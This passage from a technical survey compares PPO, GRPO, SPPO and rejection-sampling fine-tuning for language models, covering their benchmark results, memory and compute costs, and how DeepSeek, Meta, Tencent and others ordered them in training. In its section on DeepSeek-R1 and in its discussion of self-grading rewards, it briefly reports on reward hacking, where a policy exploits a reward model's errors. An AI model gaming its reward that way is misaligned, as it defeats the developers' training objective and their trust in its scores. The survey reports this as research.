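Sequence-level PPO (*SPPO*; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the value model but uses it only to predict the chance that the policy will solve a given prompt. SPPO subtracts this prediction from the reward and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the completion. Like GRPO, it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a completion, but it needs only one completion per prompt.

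They trained two models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using a verifier and completions of up to 8,192 tokens. Batches had 256 completions for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one, and ordinary PPO used $\lambda = 1$. The scores are average percentages on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
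| RLOO | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is one point or less, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary across seeds, so it is safer to treat the two as level. A 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model scored slightly higher still, at 58.6%, so predicting whether a policy can solve a problem does not seem to need a large network.

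The value model was not especially accurate. On 200 problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured pass rates. The predictions were also too close together, at about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it nearly always solved. PPO therefore gave a failure on an impossible problem an advantage of about −0.5, where GRPO would have given zero, and this added noise to the updates.

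Ordinary PPO left the smaller model slightly worse than before training. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues stopped PPO after 500 steps because its performance had collapsed. Training the value model with SPPO's loss function did not help, so SPPO's advantage must come from using one prediction per prompt instead of one per token.

### VAPO and SAO

Two other methods with value models have reportedly outperformed methods without them. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 60 when trained with VAPO and 50 when trained with DAPO. VAPO includes several of DAPO's changes to GRPO, such as the wider clipping range, so those changes cannot explain the difference. But VAPO's supervised loss on correct completions may explain part of it.

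SAO, or single-rollout asynchronous optimisation, trains agents on one completion per prompt. According to Wei and colleagues, SAO did well against GRPO with 128 completions per update, and VAPO did so with 512, but each result comes from a single batch size. In their terminal experiments, PPO led only at those two batch sizes, and GRPO had caught up by 2,048. SAO and VAPO might lose their lead in the same way, but this would need testing with larger batches.

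### Which disagreements the settings explain

Differences in $\lambda$ explain DeepSeek's result and part of the result from Wei and colleagues. In both, PPO performed worse than GRPO when PPO relied heavily on the value model's later predictions, and roughly as well when it did not. The maths results agree despite large differences in model size.

Several of the other rankings are consistent with the combined effect of batch size and task length. VAPO and SAO did well on long tasks with moderate batches, where the noise in GRPO's gradient should be greatest. Xu and colleagues' search agents wrote at most 500 tokens per response, and the tool calls were also short, so GRPO should catch up with PPO early. It did at least as well as PPO in most of those comparisons, but that may also be because it trained on more data. If the batch size of 512 counts prompts, GRPO trained on five times as many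 completions as PPO.

SPPO's PPO baseline is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 1$ with 256 completions, and it trailed GRPO by three points. In Wei and colleagues' closest setting, $\alpha = 1.5$ with 256 completions, PPO was slightly ahead. PPO also trailed GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. The extra information that Wei and colleagues gave their value model probably doesn't explain the difference, since removing it barely changed accuracy. Pretraining the value model is a more likely explanation, because Yuan and colleagues found that a value model without pretraining can ruin early training. The commands that Wang and colleagues published for SPPO include no warm-up for the value model, and their PPO runs may have lacked one too. Repeating those runs with a pretrained value model would be an easy way to test this.

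No combination of these settings explains the collapses. The argument about bias and noise concerns how accurate the direction of a single update is for a fixed policy, but a collapse builds up over hundreds of updates. GRPO collapsed in search agents but stayed stable in tool use. PPO collapsed in tool use and stayed stable in search agents, though it failed there too when the reward or prompt changed. Each result comes from one research group and one training program, so an implementation flaw could have caused any of them.

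The experiments also don't establish how PPO and GRPO rank with learned rewards. The closest evidence on GRPO comes from the pendulum task, whose reward is graded like a reward model's score. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of up to 16, any group containing both passes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so dividing by it changes the group's weight only moderately. Graded rewards have no such minimum. In the 25-action pendulum task, standard deviations near the top of the range came to be 657 times as large as those near the bottom, and GRPO with the division fell behind GRPO without it. In HalfCheetah, the groups' standard deviations stayed within a factor of about three, and the division made no difference. Someone training with a reward model can measure this variation during the run before deciding whether to keep the division.

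## Memory, computation and running time

PPO's value model can improve training with small batches, but it is a second large network to store and train. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs the least memory and the fewest operations, although it discards most of its samples. How much these differences matter depends largely on how long the completions take to generate.

### What has to fit in memory

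Training a parameter takes eight times as much memory as just using it. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual breakdown for training with Adam, the standard optimiser, in a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Each trained parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient, and 4 each for a more precise copy of the value, a running average of the gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its value. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB if trained and 14 GB if frozen.

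If all the models have 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| Rejection sampling: sampling stage | – | Policy, reward model | 28 GB |
| Rejection sampling: fine-tuning stage | Policy | – | 112 GB |

PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs, while GRPO and the fine-tuning stage need two each. Using a verifier and no KL penalty removes the need for the frozen models. PPO then needs 224 GB, and the other two need 112 GB each, so GRPO needs no more memory than supervised fine-tuning.

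These sums leave out two large items. One is activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps during training to compute gradients. The memory they take up grows with the number of tokens in the batch. A trainer can discard them and recompute them later, which adds about one forward pass.

The other is the generation cache, which stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text at each step. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. When sampling 64 completions of 4,096 tokens at once, it would take 137 GB, almost as much as all of GRPO's models. Many newer models share cached vectors between parts of a layer and need several times less memory for the cache.

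### Ways to reduce it

Trainers rarely keep a full copy of everything on each GPU. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) calculates the memory needed when a model's weights, gradients and optimiser state are split, or sharded, over $G$ GPUs. Splitting all three leaves $16/G$ bytes per trained parameter on each GPU. If the frozen models are split as well, eight GPUs hold 31.5 GB each for PPO, 17.5 GB for GRPO and 14 GB for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The total stays the same, but the GPUs have to exchange weights as they compute. Splitting only the gradients and optimiser state, and keeping the 16-bit weights whole on each GPU, takes 26 GB per GPU for one trained model.

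A trainer can also move idle models to CPU memory. In the extreme case, only one model occupies the GPUs at a time, and all three methods need 112 GB of GPU memory plus space for activations and cache. Moving the models back and forth adds to the running time.

Adapters such as LoRA reduce memory use the most. If the added weights amount to 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model, training them takes 1.1 GB and the frozen original weights take 14 GB. The fine-tuning stage of rejection sampling therefore needs 15 GB. The policy with its adapter switched off can serve as the reference model, so GRPO with a learned reward needs about 29 GB and PPO about 44 GB.

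PPO can also use a smaller value model. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter value model with one of 1.5 billion cuts PPO's calculated total from 252 to 164 GB. Measured savings have been smaller than calculated ones. When Wang and colleagues made this replacement in SPPO, peak memory fell by 12.8%, although memory for the trained models alone should have fallen by 39%. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with two value models of 1.7 billion each, because a single small one did worse than a full-sized one. Peak memory fell by 20%, compared with a calculated 38% for the trained models. The policy's activations and the generation cache don't shrink with the value model, and training software may already have sharded or offloaded much of the memory included in the calculation.

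### Operations per sampled token

A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many. Training on a token therefore costs $6N$. If rejection sampling keeps one of $n$ completions and trains on it once, the counts per sampled token are:

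| Task | PPO | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Reward model | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Reference model | 2N | 2N | – |
| Value predictions | 2N | – | – |
| Training the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N/n |
| Training the value model | 6N | – | – |
| Total | 20N | 12N | 4N + 6N/n |

The figures in the table are for models of the same size, a kept completion of average length and one pass over each batch. They exclude the prompt tokens and the extra computation needed for attention over long texts. They also depend on the trainer storing each token's probability during sampling. Many training programs compute these probabilities again, which adds $2N$ for PPO and GRPO. Every further pass over the batch adds $12N$ for PPO and $6N$ for GRPO. A reward model that writes out its judgement needs more than $2N$, because it has to generate text.

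The methods rank differently when compute is counted per prompt instead of per completion. PPO can use one completion per prompt, which takes $20N$ operations per token of completion length. Picking the best of eight completions and training on it takes $38N$, and a GRPO group of eight takes $96N$. GRPO needs less compute than PPO for a fixed number of completions, but it can need almost five times as much for a fixed number of prompts. Neither comparison accounts for how many completions each method needs to reach a given quality.

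### Why sampling takes so long

By the count above, sampling a token requires a third as much computation as training the policy on it. But sampling usually takes much longer, because it must finish each token before starting the next, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished completion together.

When a 7-billion-parameter model generates a single completion on an H100 GPU, the GPU has to read 14 GB of weights from its memory for every token, which takes about 4 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. A completion of 16,000 tokens therefore takes at least 67 seconds to generate, while the arithmetic for training on it would take less than a second at the GPU's top speed.

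Sampling many completions in parallel is much faster than sampling them one at a time, because each read of the weights serves all of them. The benefit shrinks as completions finish. *APRIL* (2025) found that on three datasets, more than half of the completions ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran almost to the limit (32,768 tokens for one dataset). In the training runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) monitored, the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76% of the sampling time. *BatchGen* (2026) sampled 256 completions at a time from DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20 GPUs. The last eight or fewer, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30% to 80% of the sampling time.

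Those 256 completions belonged to 256 different prompts, so long completions delay PPO too. In synchronous training, the update waits for the whole batch with either method. In asynchronous training, PPO can score and use each completion as soon as it ends, but GRPO can't compute any advantage in a group until the whole group is complete. If 5% of completions are very long, 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of sixteen contain at least one.

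*TAILROLL* (2026) stops completions that are still running once enough of their group has finished, while APRIL carries them over to later steps. Stopping them makes the estimate of the group's mean reward too high if long completions fail more often than short ones.

How much of the training time goes on sampling depends strongly on the permitted length:

- *RollPacker* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 32 H800 GPUs, with completions of up to 16,000 tokens. Sampling took about 70% of each step, scoring 5% to 13% and training 21% to 23%.
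- *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same limit, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.
- *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured shares from 64% to 82%, rising with the maximum length.

Sampling doesn't always take up most of the running time. *Unlocking the Critic* describes a PPO run that trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with completions of up to 4,096 tokens. The median step took 490 seconds, including 135 seconds (28%) for sampling and 134 seconds for updating the value model. Each step used 1,024 completions, enough for every GPU to generate many at once, and the low token limit kept a few very long completions from prolonging sampling.

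### What more hardware can hide

The complexity analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* separates work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Depth sets a lower limit on running time, no matter how many GPUs are available.

PPO requires more computation than GRPO, but both generate completions one token at a time, so a completion of $T$ tokens takes about $T$ sequential forward passes. Scoring and training don't have to proceed token by token. If extra GPUs are available, PPO can train its policy and value model at the same time on separate GPUs, so the value model adds GPU-hours but little or no running time. Fine-tuning on stored completions requires no sampling in the training loop.

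The analysis also gives formulas for overlapping the stages. Suppose sampling takes $S = 70$ seconds, scoring $A = 8$ and training $U = 22$, roughly RollPacker's proportions:

| Schedule | Time per step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | S + A + U | 100 |
| Score each completion as it finishes | max(S, A) + U | 92 |
| Sample the next batch during training | max(S + A, U) | 78 |
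| Both | max(S, U) | 70 |

These ideal figures ignore the time it takes to move data between GPUs and score the last completions. Even so, no schedule takes less than the 70 seconds of sampling, which only faster decoding, shorter completions or spreading each model over more GPUs can reduce. When sampling overlaps with training, the completions come from a slightly outdated policy, and the sampler needs its own copy of the weights, which takes another 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training and sampling also work best with different layouts of the weights across the GPUs, and converting between them takes time.

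Gains can be larger than in this example when the original setup is less efficient. According to the same analysis, the RLHFuse system increased throughput by up to 3.7 times by scoring completions as they finished and filling idle time within the training stage.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids much of this scheduling problem. The policy stays fixed for a whole round, so a GPU that finishes early can start on another prompt, and the trainer waits for the slowest GPUs only at the end of the round. In Chaudhry's comparison, the trainer would have waited three times with the repeated version of filtering and 300 times with GRPO.

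### Measured costs of PPO and GRPO

GRPO can save much less than the operation counts imply. Wei and colleagues trained terminal agents with a verifier and no KL penalty, for which the counts are $16N$ for PPO and $8N$ for GRPO. With equal batches, GRPO should therefore save about half of the computation, but in their H100 estimates it saved only 18% to 29% at 2,048 completions per update.

Most of the discrepancy arises because sampling took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in these runs. If training the value model takes as many GPU-hours as training the policy, PPO uses about 1.2 times as many in total as GRPO, so GRPO saves 17%. GRPO saves a little more because it skips the training pass for groups with identical rewards.

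The same effect puts GRPO at a disadvantage when it needs more completions. In the small-batch comparison, GRPO used four times as many completions as PPO to reach a similar score. The operation counts imply that GRPO would cost about twice as much as PPO, but its estimated cost was nearly four times as high because cost rose almost in proportion to the number of completions. The batch size above which the value model is no longer worth its cost therefore depends on the cost of sampling as well as on accuracy.

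Agents also spend time waiting for commands to execute, not just for GPUs. In the terminal runs, each command took 2.6 seconds on average and completions had 26 to 30 turns, so this added more than a minute per completion on average.

SPPO saves time by using one completion per prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on four H100s and compared SPPO with GRPO using eight completions per prompt. SPPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast and its own peak after about 22 hours. Much of this advantage comes from the group size. With smaller groups, each GRPO step would have taken less computation but might have been noisier. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, replacing the full-sized value model with two small ones saved about 20 seconds per step.

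*OR Else* (2026) timed one run of each method with a learned reward and found GRPO the slowest. GRPO used about 4 GB of GPU memory during training and PPO used 5.5 to 6 GB. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the memory figures. Its GRPO program repeatedly moved the reward model between ordinary and GPU memory, which saved GPU memory but slowed training, and it limited completions to 64 tokens, compared with 128 for PPO. GRPO also had to sample two completions per prompt.

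None of these comparisons includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so its advantage in running time is inferred from its operation count and simpler schedule. The inference is fairly safe for a single round, but less so for a version that resamples at every step, such as RAFT++, which would wait for stragglers as often as GRPO does.

### Tuning, failed runs and reused samples

The final run accounts for only part of a project's compute. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates and two numbers of passes over each batch before fixing the settings for PPO's value model. Pretraining the value model took only about half a GPU-hour for mathematics but far longer for the terminal agents. This work adds little compute per run for a team that can share the result among many runs, but a considerable amount for a team that trains once.

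Failed runs can add more computing time than the value model does. If a quarter of runs collapse near the end and have to start again, the average computing time per successful run rises by a third, which is about what PPO's value model added to Wei and colleagues' largest terminal runs. A method that uses less computing time per step may therefore not use less per usable model, and published comparisons seldom report the number of attempts.

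Training can still fail without a value model. *What Broke & Why* mostly documents GRPO-type runs that went wrong on one or a few GPUs. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A search agent went through five versions as its author, Luv Verma, tried to stop its entropy from first collapsing and then exploding.

Reusing samples for several updates reduces the generation needed per update, and PPO's clipping exists partly to allow it, but reuse can make training fail. In *Unlocking the Critic*, PPO failed when it made 2 to 16 updates from each batch of 256 to 1,024 completions, with entropy either collapsing or drifting upwards. Making a single update from each whole batch kept training stable for hundreds of steps, but used each completion only once.

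GRPO can instead store old completions and mix some of them into later batches. Storing them takes little memory. *ExGRPO* (2025) kept 202,011 completions in 1.77 GB of ordinary memory while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The average step took 19% longer for that model, but only 2% longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that, with replay, each step took 13% less time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose completions had become shorter, and 24% more time for a 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached the ordinary run's final accuracy at step 151. If the ordinary run needed 200 steps to get there, replay used about 25% fewer steps but saved only about 6% of the time.

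Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes samples easiest to reuse, because supervised training accepts any stored completion. Sampling can run on spare machines or overnight, and someone can inspect the selected examples before training starts. The same samples can also be used to test several training settings. With 16 completions per prompt, sampling and scoring take $64N$ FLOPs per token of completion length, and training on the winner takes $6N$. Testing nine settings on the same samples therefore takes $118N$, or 1.7 times the computation of testing one, whereas testing nine settings for GRPO requires nine full runs. However, stored samples stop matching the model's current outputs as it trains, and in Chaudhry's experiment a single batch of them produced less than half of GRPO's gain.

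## What developers report from training released models

Most developers of released models use two of the three methods (rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO), or the same one twice, and their technical reports describe the order in varying detail. Such a report is good evidence that the sequence worked at full scale with that team's data and rewards, but not that another sequence would have done worse, because few teams can afford to train a large model twice to compare them. Developers also change the data, the rewards and the algorithm together between releases, so nobody can credit the improvement to the algorithm alone.

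### PPO and filtering before 2025

In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT introduced a training method that later developers followed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method's three steps: fine-tuning on human demonstrations, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and training with PPO against that reward model.

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, a well-documented early case of rejection-sampling fine-tuning at scale. Meta used only this method up to the fourth version. After that, it applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again. The paper contrasts the two methods in terms of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling compares many completions from one fixed policy, while PPO draws a single completion per prompt from a policy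 it has just updated. The paper notes that repeating the rejection-sampling rounds makes this difference smaller.

The reward came from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training used the safety score when the prompt was risky or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The helpfulness model's preference matched the labellers' in 63% of Meta's own held-out comparisons. The match rate was 81% when labellers had found one answer significantly better and 55% when they had found the two nearly equal, so the model's choice among similar answers was close to random.

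To limit over-optimisation, Touvron and colleagues refitted the reward models on new comparisons as the policy improved, and checked progress with another reward model trained on public data. Scores from the two kinds of reward model did not diverge, which they tentatively attribute to the repeated updates. This fits the calculation from Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, in which the first few refits help most, but Meta had no run without refitting for comparison. The PPO stage was also short, at 200 to 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At about 330 seconds per iteration, that is 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model.

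Through the third version, Touvron and colleagues trained each round only on samples from the version before, which made the third version worse at writing rhyming lines. They then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures. They also had to keep retuning the sampling temperature. For a model that had already been through some rounds, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples, above the usual 0.7 to 1.0, probably because training had made the policy's choices less varied.

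For rejection sampling, Meta generated samples only with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained the smaller models on the filtered output, which is distillation. The paper does not show whether rejection sampling or PPO works better, because Meta always started PPO from a model that rejection sampling had already improved.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta kept the filtering and replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced the year before. DPO starts from the formula for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, solved for the score:

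$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the last term cancels. One can therefore fit the policy directly to recorded comparisons by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

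where $y_c$ is the chosen completion and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training then needs no sampling, reward model or value model. The drawback is that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so training gets no feedback on what the policy writes as it changes. Running DPO in rounds, with new samples for each, partly makes up for this.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3 without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that rise came from a higher length limit rather than from the algorithm. Accuracy and completion length both jumped at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum completion length to 65,536 tokens.

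R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. The released model, R1, went through a longer sequence, which *DeepSeek-R1* sets out:

| Stage | Method | Data or reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2 | GRPO | Rules for correctness, plus the share of the reasoning in the target language |
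| 3 | Fine-tuning on filtered samples | Reasoning that passed the filter, plus data for other tasks such as writing |
| 4 | GRPO, 1,700 updates | Rules for reasoning throughout; learned helpfulness and safety rewards in the last 400 updates |

The team tested the language reward by leaving it out. The reward made the model's performance slightly worse, but the team kept it because people find the model's output easier to read with it. Few developers report such tests of single components.

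The two learned rewards applied only to general prompts. For helpfulness, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 instead of human labellers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept a pair only if the average scores differed clearly. They also kept chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. For safety, they trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, but the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

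The team used these rewards only briefly because it found that more updates could lead to reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors. In the first GRPO stage, each round of sampling produced 8,192 completions, enough for 16 updates. If this stage used the same numbers, its 400 updates took 25 rounds and about 205,000 completions, some of which were for reasoning prompts. This is early stopping at a point chosen in advance for the whole stage, and it agrees with Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves. The same number of updates may not be safe for other developers, because the point at which quality peaks depends on the reward model, the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty.

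DeepSeek avoided fitted reward models for reasoning prompts, citing reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain the reward model. The first version of its paper also describes an attempt to use process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave this up because single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". One project can't establish that this is inevitable, but the failure is informative because DeepSeek's earlier paper had introduced a version of GRPO for such rewards.

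### Filtering between two GRPO stages

Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows R1's order of stages and describes the filtering in more detail. The model has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. Supervised fine-tuning included a few tens of thousands of examples of worked reasoning, only enough to establish the format. After the first GRPO stage, the team took queries for which they had answers but no reasoning and sampled four completions for each. They kept completions whose final answer scored above a threshold and whose reasoning a language model judged coherent and grounded in the image, and they favoured queries on which the four samples agreed.

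The last filter helps exclude lucky guesses, but it also keeps easy queries more often than hard ones. If all four samples had to be right, a query that the policy solves 90% of the time would pass 66% of the time, and one that it solves half the time would pass only 6% of the time.

The team then fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on the surviving examples, mixed with the remaining direct answers. They did not continue from the GRPO policy because its outputs had become narrow. They ran this cycle once and found that sufficient.

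Both reinforcement learning stages of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used a modified GRPO. Its settings differ from those of R1's first GRPO stage:

| Setting | DeepSeek-R1 | Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 16 | 1 |
| Clipping limits for the probability ratio | −9 and 11 | 0.8 and 1.35 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | No KL term |
| Rewards divided by the standard deviation of | The group | The whole batch |

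DeepSeek's lower limit is negative, so a probability ratio can never reach it, and a token with a negative advantage keeps contributing to the update however unlikely it becomes. Tokens with a positive advantage stop contributing only when they are 11 times as likely as before. Tencent's limits are far tighter, but they should hardly matter with only one update per round. The team nevertheless found training more stable with them than with symmetric limits. A mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model could explain this, because it moves ratios away from 1 even on the first update.

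Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps tiny score gaps in GRPO from producing advantages as large as those from big gaps. This matters here because the tasks have different kinds of reward. Multiple-choice answers earn 0 or 1, while a predicted point earns $1 - d/200$, where $d$ is its distance from the target, or nothing if $d$ exceeds 200. Suppose half the points in one group earn 0.90 and half earn 0.92, and half the answers in a multiple-choice group are wrong. With a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.4, the advantages are ±0.025 for the points and ±1.25 for the multiple-choice answers.

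That fix creates a new imbalance, since small but real improvements in precision now count for little compared with right and wrong answers. The second GRPO stage may have reduced this imbalance. Tencent's team trained two copies of the model, one on graded rewards and one on pass-or-fail rewards, and then merged their weights, so each copy's advantages depended on the spread of its own kind of reward. The team gives a different reason for training two copies, which is that a single policy had to compromise between the short, decisive outputs that suit precise localisation and the longer reasoning that suits pass-or-fail tasks.

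The finished model averaged 65.6% on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2% for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest competitor of similar size. New training data and a different base model also contributed to that lead, so the difference does not measure the value of the filtering stage.

### Many specialists and one student

Lambert considers the main change of 2026 to be that developers moved from one long training sequence to training many specialist models and merging them at the end. He traces the technique to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models trained this way.

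*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The team trained a separate specialist for each domain, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier models. It varied the length penalties and context limits to produce specialists that reason at different lengths. In the last stage, it merged more than ten of these teachers into one student model. This stage replaced the reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks used for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

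The merging stage is on-policy distillation. The student writes completions, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teachers' by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This is the reverse divergence, the same direction as in KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with a teacher in the place of the optimum $\pi^*$. If every teacher counted on every prompt and the weights added up to 1, the best student would be proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers, and a single teacher could suppress a good token by giving it a tiny probability. The team intends the student to follow the relevant expert on each prompt, for instance the mathematics expert on mathematics, which avoids this.

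Other developers often run this distillation in their reinforcement learning software, setting each sampled token's advantage to $\log(\pi_{E_i}/\pi_\theta)$. The advantage is 0.92 if the student gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, and −1.61 if the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. Each token therefore gets its own feedback, whereas GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a completion. DeepSeek's team found this estimate too noisy and instead compared the teacher's and student's full distributions over the vocabulary.

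The team also changed the rewards. Rules and tests still scored tasks with checkable answers, but for other tasks the policy itself judged completions against written rubrics, replacing reward models that output a single number. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to judge and to write at the same time. The team calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. However, a policy that grades its own work may miss the faults it tends to produce. Gao and colleagues raised a similar worry about reward models from one family, and here the policy and the judge are the same network.

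Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) with reinforcement learning that incorporated preferences and self-critique. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how K2's successor, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, which Moonshot AI distilled into a single model.

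Some recent pipelines are much simpler. The developers of Mellum 2 fine-tuned two versions, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, then finished by training each separately with a variant of GRPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This reason applies only to developers who can restrict training to such prompts.

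None of the reward schemes described for these 2026 models uses a learned reward model that outputs a single score, so the description of R1's last 400 updates is still one of the few detailed accounts of large-scale GRPO training with that kind of reward. These pipelines don't use PPO either. GRPO evidently works on very large models, but its popularity is weak evidence that it works better than PPO, because teams have good reason to keep using software and settings they have already tested, as DeepSeek did.

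### What closed developers leave out

Much less is public about closed models. Touvron and colleagues complained in 2023 that the tuning of these products was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. In the passage Lambert quotes from the GPT-4 report, OpenAI credits a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better behaved, but does not say whether that process used PPO, filtering or something else. Lambert also lists the latest GPT models among those trained with several teachers, but cites no OpenAI document for this.

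This gap matters more as the share of computation spent on this kind of training grows. Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their computation. In these estimates, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The reinforcement learning that uses the most computation may therefore rely on methods that are not public.

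In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median completion took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Most published comparisons of PPO and GRPO use short mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues found that a value model tends to remain useful at larger batch sizes when tasks are longer, so PPO and GRPO may rank differently on long software engineering tasks than on mathematics.

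### Why developers use the methods in sequence

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a GRPO group of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. If supervised fine-tuning raises the pass rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%. This is one reason to fine-tune on a small set of worked examples before the first GRPO stage, although R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can do without them.

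Filtering after GRPO spreads what the policy has learned using relatively little compute. Tencent's team describes reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive way to scale reasoning, and the operation counts support this. With a verifier and no KL term, a GRPO group of 16 takes $128N$ operations per token of completion length for a model with $N$ parameters. Drawing four completions and training on one takes $14N$, not counting operations by any language model that helps with the filtering.

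A filter can also select for qualities that the reward ignored, such as readable reasoning. When developers then train an earlier checkpoint on the filtered samples, the new model doesn't inherit the habits that the GRPO policy picked up, except those that remain in the samples. It still gains some of what the policy learned from its failures, even though the filter discards failed completions, because a GRPO-trained policy makes the old mistakes less often and they are therefore rarer in the samples.

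Supervised fine-tuning accepts examples from any source, so it is also a convenient stage for adding tasks that lack a reliable reward, as DeepSeek's team did with writing. A further GRPO stage can then recover precision or, as in R1, apply a learned reward to a model that is already good. In the latter case, a few hundred updates may be enough.

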